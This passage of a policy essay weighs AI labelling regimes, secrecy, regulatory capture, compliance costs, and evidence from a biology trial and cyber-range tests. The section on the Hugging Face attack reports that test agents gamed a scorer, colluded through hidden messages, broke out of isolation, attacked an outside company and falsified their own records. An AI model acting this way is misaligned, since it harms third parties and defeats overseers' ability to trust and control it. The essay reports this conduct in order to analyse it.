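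The government can also reasonably keep the details of a cyber test secret. A good test might use real software flaws that nobody has fixed, and publishing them would reveal them to attackers. The tasks could also reveal which methods American intelligence agencies know about. If developers had the tasks in advance, they could train a model to fail them, or a model might do well only because it had seen the answers. Even a detailed table of scores might help criminals choose the best model for hacking.

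Developers also have secrets to protect. The Congressional Research Service warns that federal computers holding sensitive details of models and cyber threats could become targets. A company is more likely to hand over an unreleased model if it trusts the government not to leak it.

These arguments justify keeping much less secret than the government has. The NSA could describe the threshold in general terms, such as the ability to find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems without human help, and keep the test tasks classified. The government could also publish its rules for choosing trusted partners, who can overrule the NSA, and how long it takes to decide, without revealing anything about any flaw.

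Forlini quotes Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, who found the decision not to publish the framework "baffling" and objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. The White House hasn't given a detailed public reason for the decision. If officials want room to change the framework as they learn, they could publish revised versions, as developers do with their safety policies.

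Emergency restrictions need more secrecy at first. If officials had explained on 12 June exactly how to get around Fable 5's safeguards, anyone with access to a similar model could have tried the method. There is less reason for secrecy once the developer has fixed the weakness. The government could then have published a summary of the danger, the evidence and the repairs, without instructions that would help an attacker. The summary would also have shown other developers what to fix.

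The AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, thinks the framework misses many of the main concerns about AI safety, based on what has leaked. The executive order partly supports this view, because the NSA's test for the label covers only hacking. Publishing the framework would at least show whether officials look at other dangers during the 30 days of access.

### The risk of favouritism

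Secrecy also makes it easier for a government to abuse its power over releases. The Center for American Progress gives the example of an administration that lets the Republican National Committee use a new model before an election but denies it to the Democratic National Committee. It also imagines a president who delays one company's model but lets a competitor launch, perhaps one his family has invested in. Officials could also demand changes to a model's political answers before allowing its release.

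The think tank offers no evidence that any of this has happened. It argues from the fact that it could happen and from the administration's record, including its treatment of critics and its earlier order against what it called "woke AI". The think tank accepts that the restriction on Anthropic may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. A future president from either party would inherit the same informal powers.

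Officials could abuse this process, even if none has. They decide which models pass the threshold, who gets early access, when a broad launch can go ahead and whether to send an export letter, all with few public limits. A delay of a few weeks can matter a lot in this industry. While Fable 5 was unavailable, Anthropic's customers had to use other models, and some may not have come back.

Companies are unlikely to expose favouritism. A developer might fear that complaining about its treatment would lead to a harder review of its next model, and one that gets early approval has no reason to complain. Both also want government contracts. The duties to protect companies' secrets are sensible, but they could make it even harder for outsiders to compare how officials treat different developers.

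Much of this risk would remain even if the NSA's test were perfect, because officials could still choose whom to trust and when to intervene. Published criteria would help with decisions about whom to trust. For decisions about when to intervene, the Center for American Progress wants Congress to authorise temporary restrictions on models but require disclosure and allow court review, with a possible congressional override. Such a law would give the government a clearer power than it had in June, which some opponents of regulation would dislike. But it would also let developers compare their treatment with a written standard that a judge could enforce.

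## Whether labelling is premature: the evidence and the burden of proof

Published criteria and a right of appeal would make a label fairer but wouldn't prove that it was needed. Nobody has shown that a general-purpose AI model has caused harm on the scale that California's law calls catastrophic. Predictions of such harm rest on tests, scenarios and smaller accidents. Some critics therefore want governments to wait for better evidence before restricting anyone.

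### The case for waiting

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor set out an influential version of this view in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They expect AI to change society gradually, as earlier general-purpose technologies did, and they doubt that anyone can put a useful number on the chance of an AI catastrophe. An insurer can estimate the chance of a car crash from past crashes, and a poker player can work out the odds from the rules. Forecasters of AI catastrophes have no track record or precise theory to work from, so they rely on personal judgement, and their estimates often differ by a factor of ten or more.

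Narayanan and Kapoor call a risk "speculative" if it might be zero and further research could settle the question. Early in 2025, for example, astronomers gave an asteroid named YR4 about a 2 percent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, until more measurements settled the question. The risks Narayanan and Kapoor call speculative include catastrophic misalignment, a disaster in which an AI system pursues goals its makers didn't intend. They think companies would try such a system on less important work first, and so would catch the problem early. They regard the risk of biological weapons as real, but point out that information about these weapons is already online, and that controls on dangerous materials work whether or not an attacker uses AI.

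They also warn that regulation can freeze categories before people understand the technology. For example, a law that treats all hiring software as high-risk covers a program that only reads scanned documents as well as one that rejects applicants. Compute thresholds partly support this concern, since California's SB 53 kept the threshold from the vetoed SB 1047 despite Governor Newsom's criticism. But some early rules are easy to undo, as President Trump showed when he ended Biden's label.

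Other sceptics think the predictions have already failed. Freethink's *The AI vibe shift* points out that models have passed 10^26 FLOP, the supposed threshold of danger, including some that anyone can download. It describes fears of an existential threat as fanciful. However, the first models above that threshold came out less than two years ago. If the chance of a catastrophe were 5 percent a year, two years without one would still be 90 percent likely. Even at 20 percent a year, they would be 64 percent likely. The absence of a catastrophe so far is therefore good evidence only against very high estimates of the risk. *AI is not normal technology*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, similarly argues that even if AI's effects arrive gradually at first, it doesn't follow that AI will keep behaving like earlier technologies.

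In *Regulating AI Development*, Steven Koonin of the Hoover Institution (2026) raises a different objection. He accepts that advanced AI raises legitimate concerns but doubts that safety tests before release would work, because the risks are broad, people can use a model in many ways, and the technology changes fast. He also argues that no country can control development elsewhere, because although inspectors can look for uranium enrichment plants, a training run looks like weather forecasting from the outside, and anyone can copy the finished model in seconds. He still thinks domestic rules can make developers more open and accountable. More evidence of danger wouldn't answer his objection, since he already takes the danger seriously.

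### A biology trial with 153 beginners

Models score very well on tests of biological knowledge, which is one reason people fear they could help someone make a weapon. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, examined whether that knowledge helps beginners in a real laboratory. They recruited 153 people around Boston with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025.

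An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the models' safety filters switched off. The other 76 had only the internet. Everyone worked alone on five tasks that stood in for the steps of building a virus from a known genetic sequence. The researchers gave them goals but no instructions, and the staff who judged the results didn't know which group each sample came from.

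The study mainly measured how many people completed the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing virus particles. Four people with AI did so (5.2 percent), compared with five people without it (6.6 percent), a difference that chance could easily explain.

The AI group had higher success rates on four of the five tasks, but none of these differences was statistically significant among all participants. The clearest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8 percent succeeded with AI and 55.3 percent without it. That gap was significant among people who attended nearly every session. The AI group also tended to get further before failing, and a larger share of it had succeeded at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

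The participants' accounts suggest why the models didn't help more. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource. Over the weeks, people with AI came to think less of its help, while people without it grew more convinced that it would have helped them. In the DNA task, the models often suggested the wrong sequences and materials, and beginners may not have known enough to notice.

### What the trial can and can't rule out

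The trial did not detect an effect, but this does not show that there was none. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19 percent without AI and 40 percent with it, but the tasks proved much harder than they expected. With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a real difference. If AI had doubled the odds of completing the core tasks, the success rate would have risen from 6.6 percent to about 12 percent. Hong and colleagues calculate that a trial of this size would have detected such an effect only about 36 percent of the time.

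The researchers later combined the results from all five tasks to get a more sensitive estimate. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 percent credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. AI might therefore have slightly reduced people's chances of success or more than doubled them. A fivefold improvement looks very unlikely for these beginners and models.

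This is good evidence against treating a model's exam results as a measure of danger, which supports the sceptics. It is less informative about the people governments should fear most. A trained biologist could spot a model's mistakes and ask it better questions, so might gain more from it than a beginner would. A real attacker would also face obstacles that the trial left out, such as obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory. The researchers warn against using their results as a worst-case estimate.

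The models have improved since then. In December 2025 Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, found that they far surpassed PhD-level experts in some aspects of biology and chemistry, according to MLex (2025). The safeguards on every model it tested could still be bypassed. Anthropic now treats its recent models as able to help make known weapons, partly because it can't rule this out. These findings justify concern, but they don't measure how much the models would help a person in a laboratory. Governments would learn more from repeating the trial with models from late 2026 than from another set of expert-level scores.

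Defences outside the models matter too. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), Narayanan and Kapoor recommend screening orders for synthetic DNA and tracking access to dangerous materials. These measures would help against any attacker. But Koonin warns that AI could design new sequences that existing screening databases might not recognise. If so, governments can't assume that today's defences will work equally well against an attacker who uses AI.

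### Cyberattacks in tests and in practice

The evidence on hacking is stronger and has changed faster. AISI tests models on "cyber ranges", simulated computer networks that a model has to break into and move through without human help. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a range called The Last Ones, which imitates a small, weakly defended company network. In later AISI tests, a newer version of the model completed that range in six of ten attempts and completed another range, which no model had solved before, in three of ten.

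The institute then built harder ranges. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, describes the hardest so far, which has stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. Both models in the title solved it in every completed run, while OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra needed just over five hours, and the speed of progress surprised the institute, according to Geo News' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026).

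AISI also estimates the length of the hacking tasks that models can complete with 80 percent reliability, measured by the time a human expert would need. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, which would multiply it by about 2.8 in a year. By February 2026 it had revised the doubling time to 4.7 months, which would multiply the length by nearly six in a year. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that newer models have outpaced the projections again.

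These tests show what a model could do under favourable conditions. AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards for the Zero Energy test, and members of the public wouldn't get the same help with those safeguards on. AISI noted that its earlier ranges had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off an alarm. A real bank might notice the intruder within five hours and disconnect it.

On 3 November the head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned of a possible "unprecedented rise" in cyber incidents. Software companies were finding and fixing far more flaws than before, but experts hadn't yet seen a matching rise in attacks that exploited them (Martin, 2026, *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*).

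Three weeks later the agency announced that it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*, explains that attackers were combining automated hacking software with cheap open models or illegally resold access to other models. The software made their attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent. However, the agency found that the attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses, and that ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen. The attacks were also noisy, so they were easy to detect. Faisal (2026), in *UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks*, reports that some caused downtime and others gave the attackers a foothold in a network.

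The autumn attacks show that AI is already making a common crime worse, but they are a poor argument for labelling the most capable models. Such a label would mostly miss attackers who use cheap open models, and their victims would have gained more from updating their software. The Zero Energy result is a better argument because it gives some warning of what cheap models may do later. In 2025 AISI found that open-weight models were six to ten months behind the frontier, and the gap later narrowed. If that continued, an open-weight model might be able to solve Zero Energy in 2027. But AISI cautions that its measurements of the gap don't show whether open models will match the most recent jumps in capability.

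Experts also disagree about whether attackers or defenders gain more from these abilities. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that programs have found software flaws at superhuman speed for years, and that defenders benefited because they had better access to their own systems. But those programs don't usually go on to break into a network and move through it, so the comparison is incomplete. David Chismon of the NCSC expects attackers to gain more in the short term, because automated defences aren't yet mature enough to rely on. Both views could be right for different victims, since a large software company may repair a flaw within days while a hospital may run the old version for years. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect real danger for hospitals, schools and power grids.

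### The Hugging Face attack and loss of control

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July without anyone telling them to. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives the most detailed outside account of why. OpenAI was testing the hacking skill of tens of thousands of agents, each of which had to break into a piece of software and retrieve hidden data as proof. Some tasks were impossible by mistake. Agents that were supposed to work in isolation found a way to leave messages for each other, and about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

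Many of the agents were looking for a way to fool the automatic scorer. Within hours they worked out how to produce the hidden data without doing the tasks. But they wrongly believed the scorer would check how they got it, so they kept looking for ways to tamper with the test or disguise what they had done. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the scorer worked, even though they recognised that the attack was outside their assigned tasks. METR also found that agents had falsified parts of their own records in roughly 7 percent of the transcripts it evaluated, though only on a small scale.

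Narayanan and Kapoor argued that trying systems on less important work would reveal bad behaviour before it could do much damage. The July test did reveal bad behaviour, but it also harmed an outside company, and the agents remained active for days. Early trials offer much less protection if a model can escape from them. However, the agents were trying to pass a test, and nothing in METR's account suggests that they were seeking lasting power. This fits Narayanan and Kapoor's view that deceptive behaviour is an engineering problem, although evidently a harder one than OpenAI had allowed for.

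METR's account has limits. Its three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had to rely heavily on AI agents, which are often unreliable, to analyse more than a thousand very long transcripts. OpenAI could remove confidential information, but METR judged that the report mentions every important removal. METR took no payment, though it accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth about $400,000.

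OpenAI has also described earlier incidents during training and a later break-in by agents into its own systems, which METR didn't investigate. Similar escapes have happened at Anthropic and Meta. None of these incidents is known to have come close to California's threshold for catastrophic harm.

In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of METR's investigators called the July attack "a major warning shot" and thought it might be the last. This is a personal forecast, and the evidence needed to test it is still missing. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants investigators to find out whether particular training runs taught the agents to behave this way and whether the planned repairs would work, which could take months. Better tests might remove most of the danger if the cause was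 a badly designed test, but if developers' usual training methods produce this behaviour, more capable models could repeat it with worse results.

### How much evidence a government needs

Researchers can sometimes test AI with randomised trials like those often used in medicine, as the biology study shows, but nobody can run one for catastrophes. Bommasani and colleagues think the science of testing AI is too young for policy to depend on one kind of evidence, so they would also use historical comparisons and simulations. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that such methods can give a reliable probability. They add that a liberal state shouldn't restrict people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject.

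Narayanan and Kapoor fear that lawmakers will act early and lock the wrong categories into law. Bommasani and colleagues draw on the history of the internet to argue that early decisions about a technology's design can become very hard to change, so doing nothing has lasting effects too. The choice depends on which mistake would be easier to correct. A duty to publish a safety report can be repealed, whereas an open-weight model that turns out to be dangerous can't be recalled.

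Despite their dispute, the two groups support some of the same policies. Bommasani and colleagues recommend policies that generate evidence, such as incident reporting, outside testing and whistleblower protection. Narayanan and Kapoor also support incident reporting and whistleblower protection, along with transparency requirements for developers of high-stakes systems, because these would help whether or not AI turns out to be catastrophic. California's SB 53 consists largely of such duties. The law may implement them poorly, as its failure to cover the Hugging Face attack shows, but it makes little sense to wait for proof of a catastrophe before adopting rules meant to produce evidence.

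The argument for waiting is much stronger against licences and bans than against labels. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026), the journalist Derek Thompson questioned whether AI is a normal technology. Narayanan and Kapoor replied in their 2026 essay. By their account, he thinks AI's unpredictable new abilities could justify extraordinary government powers. They answer that a measure needs a stronger justification if it responds to harm that hasn't happened, restricts people who wouldn't cause the harm themselves, or bypasses normal lawmaking.

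By this standard, the export restriction on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 needed the most evidence. It met all three conditions, and the government published no assessment to support it. SB 53 also burdens developers because of harm that others might do, but a legislature passed it and its duties are fairly light. The EU's label falls between the two, since it came from ordinary legislation but can lead to restrictions on sales. Narayanan and Kapoor see voluntary pre-release testing, which the White House was then considering, as a mild measure that could give defenders time to prepare.

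This places the burden of proof on the government, but how heavy it is depends on what the government wants to do. A supporter of labels could object that developers have most of the evidence, so they should have to show that their models are safe. Developers can reasonably be required to prove facts they can check, such as whether they ran a test properly. But no developer could prove that its model will never contribute to a disaster, so requiring that proof would amount to a ban.

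### A break-even calculation

The evidence needed to justify a label depends on the label's cost, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose the duties cost the covered developers a total of C each year. Without the label, the chance of a catastrophe involving their models is p each year, and the catastrophe would cause a loss of L. The label removes a share e of this risk.

Without the label, the expected loss each year is pL. With it, the expected loss falls to (1 − e)pL, but developers also pay C. The label is worth its cost if:

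C + (1 − e)pL < pL

Subtracting (1 − e)pL from both sides leaves C < epL, so the label pays if:

p > C / (eL)

All figures here and in the table are invented. Suppose the duties cost $20 million a year and remove 10 percent of the risk. For a $1 billion loss, they break even if the probability of the loss is 20 percent a year ($20 million divided by $100 million). For a $100 billion loss, they break even at 0.2 percent a year. The table shows how much these break-even probabilities depend on the label's effectiveness.

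| Share of the risk removed | Break-even chance per year for a $1 billion loss | Break-even chance per year for a $100 billion loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | Over 100%, so the label can't pay | 2% |
| 10% | 20% | 0.2% |
| 50% | 4% | 0.04% |

At these costs, a label would be hard to justify by disasters that barely reach California's $1 billion threshold, so the case for it depends mostly on much larger ones. A critic may therefore be right that a disaster is unlikely in any given year and still have a weak argument against a cheap label.

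The calculation partly avoids Narayanan and Kapoor's complaint about probabilities, because it doesn't require an exact value for p. If serious forecasts of a $100 billion loss ranged from 1 to 10 percent a year, all of them would exceed the 0.2 percent break-even point. But if they ranged from 0.01 to 10 percent, some would fall below that point and others above it, so the result would depend on which forecast was right.

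### What the formula leaves out

The formula covers only one size of disaster. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance of a $1 billion loss and a separate 0.1 percent chance of a $100 billion loss. Each adds $100 million to the expected loss, so a label that removes 10 percent of the risk prevents $10 million in expected losses from each. Together, the two risks justify duties costing exactly $20 million, although neither reaches its break-even point alone.

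Using the formula also requires putting a money value on deaths, and people disagree about what it should be. The problem is worst for human extinction. If someone treats that loss as infinite, the break-even probability falls to zero and any label seems worthwhile, whatever it costs. Narayanan and Kapoor rightly object that calculations with infinities tend to give absurd results.

C should include more than the cost of paperwork. If a label led officials to delay a useful model and its users lost $500 million, the total cost would rise from $20 million to $520 million, and the break-even probability for a $100 billion disaster would rise from 0.2 percent to 5.2 percent. A label could also increase the danger, which would make e negative. Narayanan and Kapoor fear that policies limiting powerful AI to a few companies would do this, because many products would then share the same weaknesses.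 If a particular label had this effect, no probability of disaster would justify it.

The formula also compares having a label with never having one, whereas critics who call labels premature may only want to wait. If the chance of a $100 billion disaster is 1 percent a year, a label that removes 10 percent of the risk reduces the expected loss by $100 million a year. Waiting a year would save $20 million in duties but lose that reduction, for a net cost of $80 million.

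Waiting could still be worthwhile if a poor first rule would be hard to change. Suppose another year of research would let lawmakers write a rule that removed 20 percent of the risk for the same cost. The better rule would prevent an extra $100 million in expected losses every year, so it would make up for the delay within its first year. If lawmakers could easily amend the first rule, they would do better to start at once and improve it later.

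People who disagree about labels may be disagreeing about different parts of the formula. The Freethink author and METR's investigator have very different views of p. Koonin takes the danger seriously but doubts that tests before release would reduce it much, so he mainly disagrees about e. A company facing a licence requirement may care most about C.

The biology trial, the cyber ranges and METR's investigation help estimate p and, to some extent, L. None of them measured e. Regulators could begin to estimate e by comparing how often models escape during tests at developers with and without a label, but they would need reliable incident reports from both groups.

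## Whether the label diverts attention or favours large companies

A label can also have drawbacks for people who never train a model. Critics argue that talk of catastrophe makes the public care less about the harms AI already causes. They also argue that rules about catastrophe take up time legislators and regulators could spend on those harms, and that labels help the large companies that receive them. Any of these three claims could be true while the others are false, though people often treat them as one objection.

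### Public concern about present harms

*Big bang, low bar* quotes a 2023 plea from the editors of *Nature* to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". If such talk does divert attention from present risks, reading about an AI apocalypse should make people worry less about deepfakes or biased software.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three online experiments between February and June 2024, with 9,300 participants in the United States and 1,500 in Britain. They registered their hypotheses in advance. One group read five headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to humanity. Other groups read about AI's immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times to keep the style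 the same across groups. Participants then rated, among other things, how capable AI was of causing various outcomes and how much those outcomes would matter.

The catastrophic headlines raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They didn't consistently lower concern about immediate harms. In the first experiment, ratings of AI's ability to cause those harms rose by 0.18 points. Participants thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones, even after reading the catastrophic headlines.

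In the second experiment, however, people who had read the catastrophic headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. The difference was not quite statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests, and there was no such drop in the larger third experiment. The correction matters because they had registered 69 hypotheses, and even if none of the effects were real, about three would look significant by chance at the usual 5 percent level.

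The experiments are good evidence against a simple version of the objection, but they measured the effect of five headlines, not years of news coverage. They also used a control group that read nothing, whereas a newspaper that prints a story about extinction may drop one about deepfakes.

A survey of the public also can't show what happens to legislators. People can worry about two dangers at once, but a committee has limited time for hearings. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) accepts the experiments as evidence against distraction among individuals, but leaves open the effects on funding, expertise and regulatory attention. It cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can make documented social and environmental harms less visible. A more direct test would be to brief some legislative staff on catastrophic risk and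 others on an unrelated topic, then compare how they rank a list of bills.

### The time of legislators and regulators

The best example for critics who say the label diverts attention comes from the EU. In 2026 it amended the AI Act with a package called the AI Omnibus, which postponed the rules for high-risk uses, such as sorting job applications, to 2 December 2027, and the rules for high-risk AI built into regulated products to 2 August 2028. The European Commission still began enforcing the rules for general-purpose models on schedule in August 2026. Developers of labelled models must therefore assess whether their models could help someone make a nerve agent more than a year before the high-risk rules apply to employers' hiring software.

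But the same package banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. The ban took effect on 2 December 2026 and brought the number of practices the Act prohibits to nine, according to the European Commission. Since August, chatbots have also had to tell users they are talking to an AI, and deepfakes have had to carry a label. Uuk reports that in November, while the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about escaped models, it was also asking for comments on a template for assessing how high-risk uses affect fundamental rights.

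The EU might have postponed the high-risk rules even if nobody had mentioned catastrophe. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) cites reports that the Commission uncritically adopted the industry's call to "simplify" the Act. The high-risk rules also cover many more companies than the rules for frontier models, so more companies had a reason to ask for a delay.

The Code of Practice, which requires companies to assess four specified risks, offers better evidence that a focus on catastrophe can draw attention away from other harms. Birhane and colleagues cite an account that successive drafts weakened the Code until its human rights protections were optional. But companies may have resisted those protections because of their cost, whatever they thought about catastrophe.

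California passed SB 53 as one of four AI transparency bills in less than a month, according to *The U.S.'s biggest state by population and economy passed four AI transparency*. That autumn Governor Newsom also signed laws on companion chatbots and deepfake pornography. Some campaigners against present harms supported SB 53. KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes* reports that more than 20 technology and youth-safety groups wrote to Newsom backing the bill and drew a comparison with the early years of social media. However, KQED notes that few bills on AI and social media get out of committee, so a bill on present harms could have failed for lack of time without much notice.

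State officials have also gone to court over present harms. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight attorneys general followed in October. According to Tech Policy Press, the eight alleged that the company had presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not.

Governments have continued to act on present harms, but nobody knows whether they would have done more without the labels. Public alarm about AI could have led to both rules on present harms and rules on frontier models, so both could increase even if each slowed the other a little. Researchers could look for bills that sponsors dropped to make room for a frontier law. They could also compare states that passed such laws with similar states that didn't, but the comparison would be weak because only three states have passed one so far. In Brussels, records of how AI Office staff spent their time would show whether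 work on frontier models had taken people away from other duties.

The two kinds of rule might also work better together. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) uses game theory to study a developer that builds a general-purpose model and specialist companies that adapt it. In its analysis, a weak safety standard that applies only to the specialists can make the technology less safe than having no standard. This could happen if, for example, the developer did less safety work because it expected the specialists to do more. Appropriate standards for both the developer and the specialists improve safety and performance. The result is mathematical and isn't based on observing real companies, but it gives people who care mainly about present harms a reason to want duties on developers too, though those duties need not concern catastrophe.

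### The label as advertising

A company might benefit when a government declares its model powerful enough to be dangerous. Investors could take the label "covered frontier model" as official confirmation that the company is ahead of its rivals, and customers could take it as a sign of quality.

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) discusses a related claim, that talk of existential risk has increased hype and investment and so distracts from current harms. It offers the simpler explanation that ChatGPT's success attracted the investment, and that the investment then made people more worried about existential risk. Even if the talk did bring in money, it wouldn't follow that anyone paid less attention to current harms.

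Some investors think the warnings are bad for business. In August 2026, Gavin Baker complained that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had made the public more hostile to AI and so increased opposition to data centres (Kahn, 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'*). Amodei replied that the main cause was a lack of trust, and that AI companies, including his own, had not yet delivered on their promises to benefit the world. The warnings could both help and hurt AI companies, since the same warning could impress a fund manager and frighten someone living near a planned data centre.

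Governments that want to help their own AI companies don't seem to regard the label as valuable publicity. France and Germany, for example, want a higher EU threshold, which could free Mistral's models from the label. The EU also hasn't published its list of labelled models, which limits the label's use as advertising. A better test would compare the change in a company's sales after an official designation with the change at similar companies that didn't receive one. Requests for the label from companies just below a threshold would also suggest that it has publicity value.

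### Who lobbied for and against the laws

*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) cites Ernesto Dal Bó's definition of regulatory capture as the process by which special interests influence what the government does. A few companies with a lot at stake can organise more easily than millions of people who each have a little at stake. The paper also cites Thomas Metcalf's argument that AI is especially prone to capture because the technology changes fast, companies know more than regulators, and a few companies hold most of the resources. Ball adds that capture doesn't have to involve corruption.

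Companies and idealists can also want the same rule for different reasons. In a common economists' story, Baptists and bootleggers both support a ban on Sunday alcohol sales, the Baptists out of conviction and the bootleggers because it removes their legal competition. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, compares AI safety advocates to the Baptists.

In October 2025, David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025). The libertarian magazine Reason (2025) argued that regulation would help only Anthropic and other well-funded companies, which can afford to comply with rules that keep newcomers out. Amodei answers that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow frontier companies and give smaller competitors an advantage, and that the effect "really depends on what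 the 'regulation' consists of".

Most large companies fought the main American laws, at least at first. Pluribus News reports that Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed California's SB 1047 in 2024, while Anthropic wrote after amendments that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs". More than 130 start-up founders and the start-up investor Y Combinator also signed a letter against it, according to Local News Matters' *Why Silicon Valley is trying so hard to kill this AI regulation* (2024), so small companies also thought it would hurt them.

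The two sides were similar a year later in the debate over SB 53. Government Technology names Meta and OpenAI among the bill's largest opponents, and the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists Anthropic among its supporters, alongside labour and AI safety groups. After Newsom signed the bill, Meta called it a positive step.

In New York, investors led much of the opposition to the RAISE Act. Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch* found that the American Innovators Network, a group backed by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, had signed lobbying contracts worth more than $250,000 in the state in 2025. The network also spent more than $100,000 on digital advertising against the act and other bills. But there were start-ups and investors on both sides. The act's sponsor, Alex Bores, compared the opponents'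 tactics to those of the tobacco and oil industries.

Anthropic has repeatedly backed stricter rules than its rivals wanted. This record fits a charge of commercial self-interest against Anthropic, but not the idea that the leading companies jointly designed the labels to keep others out. In July 2026, Anthropic supported a Massachusetts bill that would require independent testing for catastrophic risks every six months. OpenAI endorsed a version without that requirement, according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026). Sincere concern and commercial interest could both explain Anthropic's position. A company can also benefit from a law it opposed, because once it has paid to comply, it gains if newcomers have to pay as well.

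Companies can capture policy by blocking rules as well as by shaping them. Birhane and colleagues analysed 100 news articles, 75 of them from Reuters, and recorded 249 instances of tactics such as lobbying, private meetings with regulators and stretching existing law. The most common justifications were all arguments for weaker rules, namely that regulation stifles innovation, creates red tape and threatens the national interest. They call the study mainly descriptive, and it doesn't measure how often capture occurs.

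*How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* draws on interviews with 17 experts, who mostly feared that regulatory capture would produce no rules, weak rules or rules that overemphasise some goals. A label could fall into the last group if it made officials concentrate on catastrophe. The best evidence for Sacks's version of capture would be a clause in the final law that a large company had drafted and that burdened its smaller rivals more than itself.

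### What compliance costs

Published estimates of compliance costs are small compared with the cost of building a frontier model. The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (December 2023) estimated the cost of complying with the strictest rules then under negotiation. It added up the costs of internal testing, outside testing, documentation and quality management, assuming that five extra people would spend at least three months testing each model.

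| Training compute | Compliance cost per model | Share of total investment |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | About €820,000 | 1.34% |
| 10^25 FLOP | About €980,000 | 0.42% |
| 10^26 FLOP | About €1.4 million | 0.07% |

The think tank, which supports regulation, called these costs negligible and recommended stricter rules for models trained with more than 10^24 FLOP. But its figures partly support the critics. Compliance takes up about 19 times as large a share of the smallest model's budget as of the largest model's, because much of the work costs the same whatever the model's size. The estimate is based on a draft of the AI Act that differs from the final version, and it predates the Code of Practice.

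In *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic*, Rinehart (2025) asked several leading chatbots to estimate the work that an early draft of the RAISE Act would require. Their answers ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year and from 280 to 1,600 hours in later years. At $200 an hour, the highest estimate would be $562,000, or about 0.11 percent of revenue for a company that earned $500 million. Rinehart thinks the wide range shows how unpredictable the law's costs could be, but chatbots may just be poor at this kind of estimate.

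Neither estimate includes the cost of delaying a release, which could be much larger. Sacks warned that an AI regulator would "create long queues as AI models wait for testing and approval". A start-up with six months of money left could go bankrupt while waiting, but a large company could survive the delay. This is a strong objection to licensing but a weak one to SB 53, which does not require developers to get approval for a model.

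Kahn compares AI companies to restaurants. Big chains probably find health and labour rules easier to follow than small restaurants do, yet San Francisco still has more than 3,000 restaurants. The comparison shows that competition can survive regulation. But opening a restaurant doesn't take hundreds of millions of dollars, and in an industry with only a few companies, losing even one competitor would matter more.

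Costs could also grow as more states pass laws. The Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* praises SB 53 but raises concerns about five or ten more states adopting their own definitions. A Michigan bill, for instance, would cover companies based on their spending rather than a compute threshold. A large company can assign a team of lawyers to track the differences more easily than a small one can.

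### Exemptions for smaller companies

The American laws became easier on small companies as they moved through the legislatures. California raised the revenue threshold in SB 53 from $100 million to $500 million to address opponents' concerns, according to the Assembly committee. New York's bill originally covered companies that had spent more than $100 million on training compute. That would probably have included Safe Superintelligence, a well-funded laboratory that is thought to train large models without earning revenue. Lawmakers later replaced the spending test with California's revenue threshold.

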